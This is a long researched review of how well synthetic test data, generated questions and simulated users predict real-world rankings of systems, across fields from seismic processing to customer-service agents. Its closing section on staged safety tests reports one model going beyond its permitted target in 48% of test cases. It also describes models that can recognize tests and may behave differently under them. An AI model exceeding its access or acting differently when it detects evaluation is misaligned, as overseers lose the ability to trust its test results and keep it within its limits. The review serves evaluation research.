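On overlapping recordings, every method scored higher in the field than on synthetic data, yet the two rankings agreed least. A developer who checked only whether the synthetic scores were too high would have missed this disagreement. Despite the low tau, a network called SCRN came first by more than 1 dB on both versions, so a developer who wanted only the best method would still have chosen correctly. The rankings differed lower down, where the method that came third on synthetic data came last in the field.

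With missing sensors, tau was twice as high, but the method that scored best on the synthetic set was not the best in the field. The top three synthetic scores were within 0.02 dB of each other, and the three methods that did best in the field all had synthetic scores within 0.33 dB of the top one. The synthetic set barely separated these methods, so its ranking of them meant little.

Tau also depends on the strength of the artificial interference. Liu and colleagues generated ground roll at five strengths and used the middle one for their comparison. When the calculation is repeated with their other results, tau rises with each increase in strength, from 0.24 for the weakest ground roll to 0.64 for the strongest. For random noise, the synthetic results agree best with the field at the middle strength, where tau is 0.73, compared with 0.60 for weaker noise and 0.38 for stronger noise. These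 results don't show how to choose a strength for a synthetic set without field data.

Strong echoes dominate the overall score, so the researchers also scored signals of different strengths separately within each recording. On overlapping recordings, SCRN's overall score rose from 19.4 dB on synthetic data to 25.5 dB in the field, but its score on medium-strength signals fell from 11.9 dB to 4.4 dB. The other nine methods also gained overall and lost on medium-strength signals. Either overall score would have misled a geologist looking for a faint layer.

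The study has two limitations. First, the researchers trained each network afresh on each kind of data, so the comparison concerns which method to train. A network trained only on synthetic recordings might do much worse in the field. Second, most of the "field" data are partly artificial, because for every task except ground roll the researchers added the noise, gaps or overlaps to real recordings themselves. For ground roll the interference is real, but experts produced the reference answers by processing the recordings and may have made errors.

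### Drone images: a clear leader and a close race

Zhi and colleagues made two comparisons with opposite results. In one, four systems looked for road debris in 76 real images and in 200 real frames with generated debris added. The F1 score combines the share of debris found with the share of detections that were correct.

| System | F1, real | F1, synthetic | False alarms per image, real | False alarms per image, synthetic |
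|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.742 | 0.667 | 0.26 | 1.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.542 | 0.443 | 1.55 | 2.66 |
| LocateAnything-3B | 0.518 | 0.395 | 0.38 | 2.51 |
| Rex-Omni | 0.467 | 0.262 | 1.91 | 10.24 |

To test how much the ranking depended on which images were used, the researchers drew 10,000 random resamples of each set. Gemini came first in every one, but the order of the other three systems was less certain. When the researchers repeatedly cut the synthetic set down to 76 images, all four systems kept their places in only 71% of the draws. The real images did not reliably separate the lower three either.

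The lower synthetic scores came almost entirely from false alarms. Each system found about as many pieces of debris per image as it did on the real images, and the two sets contained about the same number per image. The generator may have added specks that looked like debris and that the annotators didn't mark, or the systems may mistake generated asphalt for debris. Checking a sample of the false alarms would help show which. Some of the failure pattern was the same on both sets. The systems ranked in the same order by number of false alarms, and LocateAnything often returned nothing at all, on 29% of real images and 35% of synthetic ones. A developer could have learned from the synthetic set which system was prone to which fault, but not how often the fault would occur.

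The other comparison used four detectors of people and vehicles. The real images came from VisDrone, a public collection of drone photographs, and the synthetic ones showed scenes such as illegal parking, street vending and water rescue. The scores are average precision, from 0 to 100.

| Detector | Real | Synthetic | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | 26.4 | 5.9 |
| RF-DETR | 19.1 | 39.1 | 20.0 |
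| YOLO11m | 19.0 | 31.4 | 12.4 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.3 | 31.2 | 13.0 |

The best detector on real images came last on the synthetic ones, and three of the six pairs changed order. As with Ash and Birch, the scores shifted by unequal amounts, and the gaps between them were too small to preserve the order. The real scores span only 2.2 points, while the gains differ by up to 14. With road debris, the real scores span 0.275 and the losses differ by at most 0.13. Gemini had the highest real score and also lost the least, so it stayed first.

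Despite the reversal, a buyer who chose RF-DETR for its synthetic score would have lost only 1.3 points on the real images. The researchers didn't resample these results, so even the order on the real images could be partly luck. But the synthetic score was twice the real one, so it would have badly misled anyone who used it to predict how well the model would score on real images.

The synthetic scenes also contained too few small objects, which are usually hard to detect. The researchers compared them with real photographs of the same five kinds of scene. In the synthetic fishing, parking and rescue scenes, only about 1% of objects or fewer were as small as the smallest quarter of objects in the matching photographs. Larger objects might explain why every detector gained, but the researchers didn't test this, and these photographs were not the VisDrone images they used for the ranking.

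### Faces: similarity can rule a set out but not pick the best

Borsukiewicz and colleagues give much firmer evidence about rankings because they tested 24 models on 12 synthetic sets. The models had to decide whether two pictures showed the same person. The researchers took 3,000 matching and 3,000 non-matching pairs from each synthetic set and compared the results with those on seven sets of real photographs.

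They also measured how closely the synthetic images resembled real ones, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, and FID compares the average and spread of these numbers in two sets of images. Lower values mean greater similarity. The table shows the six synthetic sets with the lowest average FID across five real sets, and the two synthetic sets designed for testing. Spearman's rho is the average over four error measures and all seven real sets.

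| Synthetic set | Average FID | Spearman's rho with real rankings |
|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | 36 | 0.65 |
| MorphFace | 40 | 0.87 |
| DCFace | 46 | 0.77 |
| IDiff-Face | 66 | 0.59 |
| Vec2Face | 69 | 0.87 |
| HyperFace | 73 | 0.73 |
| SynMulti-PIE | 149 | 0.03 |
| ControlFace10k | 301 | −0.52 |

Across all 12 sets, those with lower FID tend to rank models better, with a rank correlation of about 0.67. Among the six sets with the lowest FID, there is no relation. A test maker could therefore have used FID to rule out ControlFace10k, but using it to choose the best set would have led them to CemiFace, which ranks models considerably worse than Vec2Face does.

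The two sets built for testing were the worst at ranking models, and the sets that rank models well were made for training. The test sets' faults are easier to understand from their image pairs than from their FID scores. In ControlFace10k, different people look too much alike. In SynMulti-PIE, some pictures of the same person differ so much that no reasonable model could match them, so good and bad models get similar results. A test set needs pairs that are difficult but possible to match, and realistic faces don't guarantee that.

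The equal error rate is a model's error rate at the setting where it wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects genuine matches. On this measure, results on SynMulti-PIE have an average Pearson's r of 0.85 with results on the real sets, but an average rho of −0.10. A few very weak models probably account for the high r, as Elm did among the invoice programs.

An agreement of 0.87 is hard to judge without knowing how well real sets agree with each other. Borsukiewicz and colleagues measured this. On their strictest measure, the share of genuine matches a model rejects when it accepts no false matches, each real set's average rho with the other sets was between 0.58 and 0.78. MorphFace, which is synthetic, reached 0.79. On this measure, it ranks models about as well as another set of real photographs would, which is probably the most we can expect from a synthetic set. Few studies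 in other fields include this comparison, though it would often make a middling correlation look better.

MorphFace's scores were close to those from real data on only some measures. Its accuracy figures differed from the real ones by 3 percentage points on average, but by 24 points on the strictest measure. An airport that had to set a threshold for its gates could use MorphFace to choose a model, but not to predict how many travellers the gates would turn away.

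Seven of the 24 models were trained only on synthetic faces, including faces from several of the generators under test. These models may have had an advantage on images from the generators that produced their training data. Leaving them out would show whether the rankings depend on that advantage.

### Networks: matching the kind of test

Van Langendonck and colleagues compared their generator, GraphUniverse, with an older one called GraphWorld. They used each to imitate five real collections of small networks, four of which were molecules. For a collection whose molecules mostly have between 13 and 46 atoms, GraphUniverse produced many networks covering that range, while GraphWorld produced one network of 1,000 nodes with the collection's average properties.

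They then ranked nine models on the real and the artificial data. Two of the models make little or no use of the links in a network and did badly everywhere. Including them raised the correlations, so the researchers also reported results without them. For the other seven models, GraphUniverse's rankings correlated positively with the rankings on real data for all five collections, while GraphWorld's correlated negatively for about half.

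GraphUniverse and GraphWorld also differ in the form of the test, so the comparison doesn't establish that GraphUniverse draws more lifelike networks. With GraphWorld, a model trains on part of a network and is tested on the rest of it. With GraphUniverse, as with the real molecules, it is tested on networks it has never seen. Another experiment suggests that this difference matters a great deal. Of the models tested, GIN was among the best on the network it had trained on and among the worst on new ones, while Neural Sheaf Diffusion showed the opposite pattern. The rankings also carried over to some extent even though the artificial task, sorting nodes into groups, differed from the real tasks. Requiring the same kind of generalization as the real task may therefore be more important than copying its content.

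GraphUniverse's own developers ran this comparison, and it ranks only seven models. All five correlations were positive, but that would happen by chance one time in 32 even if the five results were independent. They aren't, because the same models appear in all of them.

### Three older comparisons

Around 2020, researchers often tested image classifiers by adding noise, blur or artificial fog to photographs, hoping that a classifier that coped with these would also cope with new cameras and places. Raw scores can't show whether it would, because a better classifier tends to do better on everything. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) therefore used "effective robustness", which is how much more accurate a model is on changed images than its accuracy on unchanged images would predict. No artificial change gave results that correlated highly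 with those for all the natural changes, although brightness and some kinds of blur did better than most. A follow-up, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), found that some selections of artificial changes predict natural robustness much better than others. The 2020 result therefore applies to the usual selection of artificial changes rather than to every possible selection, just as ControlFace10k's failure doesn't show that all synthetic faces would fail.

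Software engineers plant small bugs, called mutants, in a program to check whether its tests would catch real ones. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just and colleagues studied 357 real faults in five Java programs. Sets of tests that caught more mutants also caught more real faults, and 73% of the real faults had a corresponding kind of mutant. In 2018, Papadakis and colleagues found that much of this correlation came from size, since a larger set of tests catches more of both. Among sets of equal size the correlation was weak, though the sets that caught the most mutants were still better at catching real faults. General ability similarly accounts for much of the correlation among image classifiers.

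The VICTRE trial (2018) relied most fully on simulation. Badano and colleagues, at the US Food and Drug Administration, simulated 2,986 patients, their breast images and the readers who looked for cancer in them. The simulation favoured three-dimensional mammography over ordinary mammography, as an earlier clinical trial had. Both trials found a clear benefit for detecting masses. For calcifications, tiny mineral deposits that can be a sign of cancer, the simulation found a small benefit, while the clinical estimate favoured ordinary mammography, though chance could explain that difference. Because the simulation compared only two methods, a random guess would have had a 50% chance of ranking them correctly.

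### The results side by side

In the table, a dash means that the results above give no evidence on the point.

| Field | What was artificial | Systems | Level | Ranking | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic processing | Recordings, and most of the interference | 10–13 per task | No, too high or too low by task | Partly; right winner on two of four tasks | No, where checked |
| Road debris from drones | Debris in real frames | 4 | No, too low | Winner yes, the rest uncertain | Kinds of fault partly, frequency no |
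| People and vehicles from drones | Images | 4 | No, too high | No | – |
| Faces, MorphFace and Vec2Face | Faces | 24 | Accuracy roughly, strict measures no | Yes | – |
| Faces, SynMulti-PIE and ControlFace10k | Faces | 24 | – | No | – |
| Networks, GraphUniverse | Networks and task | 7 | – | Partly, on all five collections | – |
| Networks, GraphWorld | Networks and task | 7 | – | No, reversed on about half | – |
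| Image classification | Noise, blur and similar changes | Many | – | Depends on the change | – |
| Software testing | Bugs | Sets of tests | – | Weakly, at equal size | 73% of real faults had a matching mutant |
| Breast imaging | Patients, images and readers | 2 | – | Yes | Masses yes, calcifications unclear |

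## Do questions and users generated by language models stand in for people?

In the comparisons so far, the artificial part was usually an image, a recording or a room. Many tests of language models need an artificial person instead. Suppose the accounting firm wants a program that answers its clerks' questions from tax manuals. The firm has the manuals but no record of what clerks would ask, so it can have a language model invent the questions. To test the program on a clerk who is confused or in a hurry, the firm can have a model play the clerk.

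### Questions written from documents

Developers usually generate test questions by picking a passage at random and asking a language model to write a few questions that the passage answers, along with the answers. A good search should then find that passage when given any of those questions. Some developers run each question through the search and keep it only if the search returns the original passage. This removes garbled questions, but it also removes questions the search can't handle, which are the ones that would reveal a weak search.

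van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tried generated questions on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG program searches a collection of documents and passes the best passages to a language model, which writes the answer. The researchers used four collections. Two are public sets based on Wikipedia, and two contain questions that people really put to assistants inside the software company Pega, with answers that experts had corrected. Each collection came with 94 to 100 human questions, and GPT-4o wrote another 100, which the researchers did not filter.

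One experiment varied the search and kept the language model fixed. The program passed the model one, five or ten passages, or ten with no minimum relevance. These four settings ranked similarly on generated and human questions. Kendall's tau between the two rankings averaged 0.84 when BLEU, a word-sequence score from machine translation, measured how close answers were to the reference answers, and 0.67 with two other measures of closeness. The other experiment kept the search fixed and compared five language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and a Llama model. The rankings of the models from generated and human questions often disagreed, and tau was negative for some combinations of collection and measure.

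Van Elburg and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the generated questions are simpler and more specific. In one of the Wikipedia sets, a person asked how many state parks there are in Virginia, and the answer depends on the year. A generated question was about which award an actor won at a particular film festival in 2009. Narrow questions leave less room for models' answers to differ, which probably matters more when comparing different models than when only the search differs. The other explanation is that GPT-4o wrote the questions and was also one of the candidates, so the style of the questions may have suited it. The rankings disagreed even on measures that ignore the reference answer, so GPT-4o's way of phrasing answers can't be the whole cause.

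The search experiment was also an easier test. Its settings differ mainly in how much text the language model receives, and more text usually helped, so any set of questions on which more text helps would rank the settings correctly. Five language models can differ in many more ways. Each set has only about 100 questions, so chance may also explain some of the disagreement between the sets. Comparing two sets of human questions would show how much disagreement chance produces.

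Even for search settings, generated questions failed on one measure, context precision, with an average tau of 0.08. This measure checks whether the most relevant passages come near the top of the search results. The first passage was nearly always enough for generated questions, so every setting scored well, but the setting that returned a single passage did clearly worse on most of the human sets. A firm that relied on this measure and on generated questions would have seen no reason to retrieve more than one passage.

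### Generators and their relatives

If a language model writes the test, systems built on the same model may have an advantage unrelated to their quality. Messick would call this construct-irrelevant variance. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) looked for such an advantage in a 2023 search-engine competition. The competition used 51 real queries, plus 18 written by GPT-4 and 13 by T5, an older language model. Both human experts and GPT-4 judged how relevant the search results were.

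The generated queries were longer than the real ones, and all types of search system tended to score higher on them. Scores were higher even when people judged the results, so lenient marking by GPT-4 can't explain the difference. GPT-4 did mark more leniently than the experts, by an average of about 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 3. A developer who generated both the queries and the marks would therefore overestimate a search engine's performance for two reasons.

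The evidence of favouritism is weaker. Rahmani and colleagues report that systems using GPT models did especially well on GPT-4's queries, but they base this on scatter plots of results for 18 queries. They didn't test it in their regression, which has no term for the combination of a GPT-written query and a GPT-based system. They did test whether GPT-4 as a judge favours GPT-based systems. Such systems gained an extra 0.032 from GPT-4's judging on one measure of search quality, which runs from 0 to 1, but had no clear advantage on another. Systems that combined GPT and T5 lost a little on the first measure.

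The rankings on human and generated material agreed moderately to well, and the researchers conclude that the bias affects the systems' scores more than their ranking. That is plausible for search systems that differ a lot, but an advantage of 0.03 could still determine which of two good systems ranks higher.

### Errors that a model plants

A scientific paper sometimes describes one method while the published code carries out another. *SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) tests whether language models can spot these discrepancies. It includes 92 real ones, collected from complaints on GitHub and from reports by researchers who tried to reproduce published work. It also includes 543 that GPT-5 planted by changing the code of 204 papers, many of them in fields such as physics, where Baumgärtner and Gurevych found few real reports. Each of 22 models read a paper with its code and listed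 the mismatches.

Across models, the share of real discrepancies found and the share of planted discrepancies found had a Pearson correlation of 0.94. This is among the best results for any generated test, and Baumgärtner and Gurevych conclude that the planted set can rank models reliably. The correlation rose to 0.98 when they left out the GPT-5 family, because GPT-5 did disproportionately well on the errors it had planted. It found 70.0% of them, the best result on that set. On the real set it was behind both Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller GPT-5 Mini, which each found 46.7%.

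A developer using the planted set would therefore have picked the model that wrote it. It is unclear how much performance the developer would have lost, since a score on 92 real cases has a standard error of about five percentage points and can't reliably separate the leaders either. The correlation is also high partly because some of the models are weak. Several families of freely available models found less than a quarter of the discrepancies, and, like Elm among the invoice programs, they are easy to rank.

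The level was badly wrong, partly because the planted set has a different mix of errors. Cases where the code contradicts the paper make up 78% of the planted discrepancies and 55% of the real ones. The hardest kind, where the code does something the paper never mentions, makes up half of the discrepancies from the reproduction reports. Some planted errors may also look out of place in the code. When the researchers showed the models only the code, the models' success fell by 48% on real discrepancies but by only 31% on planted ones.

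### A sentence hidden in a long text

Tests of how well a model uses long documents often rely on a planted fact. In the original "needle in a haystack" test, the tester inserts a sentence about eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park into a long, unrelated text, then asks the model what the best thing to do in San Francisco is. A short script can generate such tests for any text length and sentence position, with a reference answer that is certain to be correct.

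*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 59 models on needle tasks and on six other kinds of work, such as summarizing legal documents and answering questions with citations. Needle scores did not reliably predict the other results. Most models had perfect needle scores, but freely available models were well behind commercial ones on tasks that required reasoning over the whole text. RULER, a harder synthetic test, ranked Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash above the usually stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro. Yen and colleagues still kept some synthetic tasks in their benchmark, choosing those that correlated well with the applied ones.

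Several studies from 2026 found the same problem. *CoPE* (2026) compared methods for helping models handle longer inputs, and all of them had near-perfect needle scores despite clear gaps on realistic tasks. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), 24 versions of various models all scored between 99.4% and 100% on short needle texts. Some of these models can look back at every earlier word, while others must compress what they have read into a limited memory. On a test that requires reasoning about facts scattered through a text, the best of the first kind scored 55.3 and the best of the second 44.8. The researchers attribute the high needle scores to the needle itself, because a sentence announcing a "special magic number" is so unlike the text around it that even a model with limited memory can identify it as worth keeping.

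When every model scores between 99% and 100% on a needle test, the ranking is mostly noise, so a harder test might predict better. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) makes the task harder by rephrasing the hidden sentence so that it shares no keywords with the question, because models still rely heavily on matching words. These items are meant for training, but the same change would suit a test.

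Another way is to use a finer measure than right or wrong. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports on one model at successive stages of its training. The model's needle accuracy stopped improving early, which the researchers call "deceptive saturation". They then measured how much probability the model gave to the correct answer. This measure distinguishes a model that gives the correct answer 60% probability from one that gives it 99%, even though both are scored as right. It also correlated much better with the model's later results on other tasks.

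*A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (2026) gives the strongest evidence for tests that use planted facts. Its researchers built their own needle test, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with average scores on benchmarks made from real documents. Two synthetic sets built by other people had correlations of 0.70 and 0.17. The researchers are not neutral judges of their own test, and some of the 0.95 may reflect general ability. But the results show that one needle test can fail where another works, so the 2024 findings don't discredit the whole method.

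Even a hard test can be a weak guide to how models perform on other kinds of task. In *MMLONGBENCH*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 46 models that read both text and images. Their needle tasks include counting and reasoning, and no model came close to a perfect average on the longest inputs. Yet results on any single kind of task predicted the rest poorly. On the longest inputs, InternVL3-38B beat Qwen2.5-VL-32B by 52.0 to 41.6 on needle tasks, but lost by 40.3 to 64.6 when the models had to identify a pictured person or place and answer a question using many encyclopedia passages. A clerk might ask a model which of 300 invoices mentions a broken pallet, which is something like a needle search, or which suppliers have been raising their prices, which requires comparing all 300.

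### Customers played by a language model

Many systems have to hold a conversation rather than answer a single question. In τ-bench, the customer-service test, a simulated user follows written instructions, and a program then checks whether the agent left the company's database in the right state. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the user, following the same instructions on all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task. They then had 31 language models play the user with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

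To measure how closely a simulated user resembled people, they counted features of the conversations, such as polite phrases, very short messages and changes of strategy. If a feature occurs at rate M for the model and H for people, the similarity is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people were in 15.3%, which gives a similarity of about 48. The researchers averaged such figures into four scores: communication style (D₁), how the customer gives out information (D₂), how the customer seeks and gives clarification (D₃), and reactions to trouble (D₄). They combined these with two further measures in an index that runs from 0 to 100:

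index = [D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − E) + 100(1 − A)] / 6

E is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and with human users, across bands of task difficulty. A is the average error when the model rates the service in place of a person. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared separate groups of participants with each other, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

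The simulated customers were easier to serve. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. A person might just say she needs help with a return, while a simulated customer often gives a full name, email address, order number and date at once. People also complained more bluntly when something went wrong. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but it did better with most general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks. A company that planned its staffing on the highest figure would face about 64% more failures than it expected.

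The simulated customers also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 rated it as far more human-like than participants did and was more willing to use it again, though it was slightly stricter about whether the task was complete. τ-bench's automatic check is also imperfect. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful. But participants can miss a wrong entry in a database they never see, so their verdict isn't fully reliable either.

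A model can predict how often the agent succeeds without sounding like a person. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 for communication style, yet its average gap in success rates, E, was 0.096, close to the 0.081 gap when one group of participants was used to predict another. GPT-5.1 reacted to trouble much more like people did, but its gap was 0.172. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to make it behave more like their participants, some features improved, but its gap on a sample of 50 tasks grew from 0.18 to 0.29. E alone would therefore be a better basis than the 76.0 for choosing a simulator to forecast success rates. Li, Lopresti and colleagues similarly asked for simulated scans to match real ones in the recognition errors they cause rather than in how they look.

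Newer models still do not fully resemble human users. *MIMESIS* (2026) tests whether an automatic judge can tell simulated conversations from human ones. When Claude Opus 5 played the user, the judge was right about 92% of the time, although Claude's writing style scored fairly well for similarity to human writing (3.92 out of 5).

Zhou and colleagues compared simulated users with people using one agent at a time. We can use their success rates to judge how well simulated users estimate an agent's performance, but not whether simulated users would rank several agents correctly.

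### Hard tasks and other dialects

An average can also look right because errors cancel out. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks from τ-bench, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They defined difficulty by how often GPT-4o as the agent succeeded in five attempts with GPT-4o as the customer, so the simulated success rates ran from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points and averaged 50%. With participants in the United States, the same agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the simulated average. But it succeeded 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, where every simulated attempt had failed, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%. Across the six levels, the gap between the simulated rate and the rate with people averaged 15.1 points.

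The surprising result on the hardest tasks is partly due to how the researchers selected them. Simulated customers who complete a task 20% of the time will still fail all five attempts about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some of the "0%" tasks probably got that score by chance, and a new round of simulation would have raised it too. Chance in the selection doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%. The average shopping task had a simulated success rate of about 68%, so a repeat would be more likely to raise the 60% than to lower it.

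Seshadri and colleagues also compared groups of people. The last column shows the average gap, in percentage points, between each group's success rates and the simulated ones.

| Participants | Success rate (%) | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
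| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The agent served speakers of African American Vernacular English worse, even after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, its success rate was 52.1% for speakers of Standard American English and 33.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English, though only 22 people in this age group were in the latter category. A company that tested only with simulated customers would have had one forecast for everybody and would have missed this gap.

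The differences between countries are less certain. About 40 people in each country did four tasks each, which gives roughly 27 conversations per level of difficulty. With so few conversations, chance would produce an average gap of around seven points even if the simulated users matched real ones perfectly. The success rates for India, Kenya and Nigeria did not differ significantly.

An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A score published without naming the customer model is hard to interpret, and two agents tested with different simulated customers can't be compared.

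The conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with human users, and judged who was at fault in each. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with humans. In 62.2% of the failures with humans, the user was at fault, for example by misunderstanding the instructions or carrying out only part of them. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would focus on the agent's own mistakes and might never teach it to check whether the user had forgotten something.

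Some of those human errors may come from the study setup. Participants in both τ-bench studies followed written instructions about someone else's order. Someone who skims those instructions may forget the second refund, which a customer owed the money would probably remember. Role-playing participants are better evidence than a language model, but their conversations are still staged.

### Members of the public and medical advice

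*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,298 people in the UK in which simulated users would have led to the wrong decision. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Participants chose a response and named the medical conditions they had in mind. Some could consult one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a health website.

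The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots. In a further experiment, GPT-4o played the patient and consulted the chatbots. The table gives the percentage of cases with the right answer.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot given the whole scenario | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| Simulated patient using a chatbot | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| Person using a chatbot | under 34.5 | under 44.2 |

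People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that chatbot users had, which puts the control group's rate at no more than about 48%. Chatbots therefore made people in the trial worse at recognizing what was wrong, but comparing the simulated patients' 60.7% with the control group's rate would have suggested that chatbots help.

The simulated patients were also poor at predicting which scenarios people would find hard. When simulated patients chose the right response 10 points more often in one scenario than in another, people did so only an estimated 2 to 3 points more often, depending on the chatbot. For naming conditions, the estimated difference was zero or slightly negative, with wide margins of error. Simulated patients varied too little as well. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, they chose the right response in either all ten attempts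 or none.

In a sample of 30 conversations, more than half of the opening messages left out something the chatbot needed. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even so, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all conversations. They offered 2.21 possibilities on average, most of them wrong, and people often picked a wrong one or none. The largest losses of information therefore came after the chatbot had given a correct suggestion. Simulated patients seem to handle that stage far more easily.

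Exam questions also poorly predicted how well people did when using a chatbot. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions on the same conditions from a medical licensing benchmark. In several cases, a chatbot scored above 80% on these questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

The three chatbots date from 2024, and current models have more medical knowledge. But when given a full description of the case, the older models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so more knowledge could hardly have improved that result. A newer model might do better by prompting users for missing symptoms and giving one clear recommendation, but scores on a test with cooperative simulated patients would barely reflect either improvement.

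### The case for simulated users

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, make the best case for simulated users. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with one of nine language models on a maths problem or a document, then rated its help. When GPT-4o played the user with only basic instructions, it was wordy and polite, and the rank correlation between its ratings and the human ratings was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. When the researchers gave it a profile of a real user, with details such as the length of their messages and whether they pushed back, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $6.50 for a human one.

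They also had GPT-4o rate the original human conversations, which shows how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the simulated user. Its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents. Simulating the maths student as well lowered the correlation only to 0.77, so automatic rating accounted for more of the disagreement than the simulated student did. For documents, the simulated user mattered more.

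People also disagree with each other. When two participants worked on the same maths problem with the same model, their ratings differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale in 56% of pairs. Twenty participants are too few to rank two similar models reliably, but a simulated user can repeat the same conversation with every model as often as needed.

Results in practice are likely to be weaker, for two reasons. First, Dou and colleagues drew the profiles from the same conversations whose ratings they wanted to predict. A developer with a new product has no such conversations, and would have to borrow profiles from elsewhere or collect some first. Second, the correlations were calculated across 27 groups, each combining one of the nine models with a level of difficulty or a type of document, rather than across the models alone. Some of the agreement may therefore come from predicting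 that hard problems get lower ratings. For documents, people rated all but two weak models about the same.

When the researchers used their best simulated users to compare 18 models, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 for how well they worked with the user on documents, and the other scored 5.57. The scores set that one model apart but would help very little in choosing among the other 17.

Simulators trained for the role may do better. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that such simulators matched the human ratings in Dou and colleagues' conversations better than models that had only received instructions. But the four specially trained simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested were among the least human-like.

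Tests with simulated users have also correctly shown which of two versions of a system was better. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) compares a model trained on simulated interviews with the same model before that training. The trained version did better in 127 simulated cases and in a blinded trial in which psychiatrists played the patients. The main worry about training in simulation is that the model learns to please only simulated patients, but here the improvement carried over to humans playing patients. The trial doesn't show whether it would carry over to people in real distress.

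Generated questions and users therefore seem good enough for comparing versions of one system that differ in a known way, such as search settings or an extra stage of training, and for separating very weak systems from the rest. They are much less reliable for choosing between good systems from different developers, particularly if one developer also made the generator. One precaution is to generate the questions with two or three unrelated models and check whether the ranking changes. A stable ranking would make bias towards one developer's systems less likely, but it wouldn't rule out faults the models share, such as a tendency to produce overly polite users or narrow questions.

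Simulated users are also useful for finding faults to fix. If an agent books the wrong flight for a polite simulated customer who has given every detail, the developer can fix the problem right away. But an agent that fails in simulation doesn't always fail with people. On tasks where Seshadri and colleagues' agent had failed every time with a simulated customer, it completed nearly a third of its attempts with people. The developer should therefore read the conversation before blaming the agent.

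## Do staged safety tests predict how models behave in deployment?

Developers of language models want to know about behaviour that may almost never occur, such as a model deceiving its user, sabotaging its work or getting around limits on its access, so before release they write scenarios that give the model a motive and an opportunity. After an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task to see whether it would go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in normal use, did so in 48% of cases, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

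Often there is no alternative to staging a test. Months of records may not contain an example of a rare behaviour, and no records will contain a new one. If the behaviour is harmful, nobody wants to collect examples by running an unreleased model on live systems.

Staged safety tests have two problems that tests on synthetic invoices mostly lack. A language model may recognize a test and behave differently, which an invoice-reading system does not do. The failures that matter most may also be so rare that even a large test will probably miss them.

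### Recognizing a test

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work, but it still fell short of a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026).

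Newer models are better at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, and they scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Part of the score may come from the choice of transcripts, because agent sessions make up 44% of the real ones but only 24% of the tests. A model that called every chat a test and every agent session real would score 0.60.

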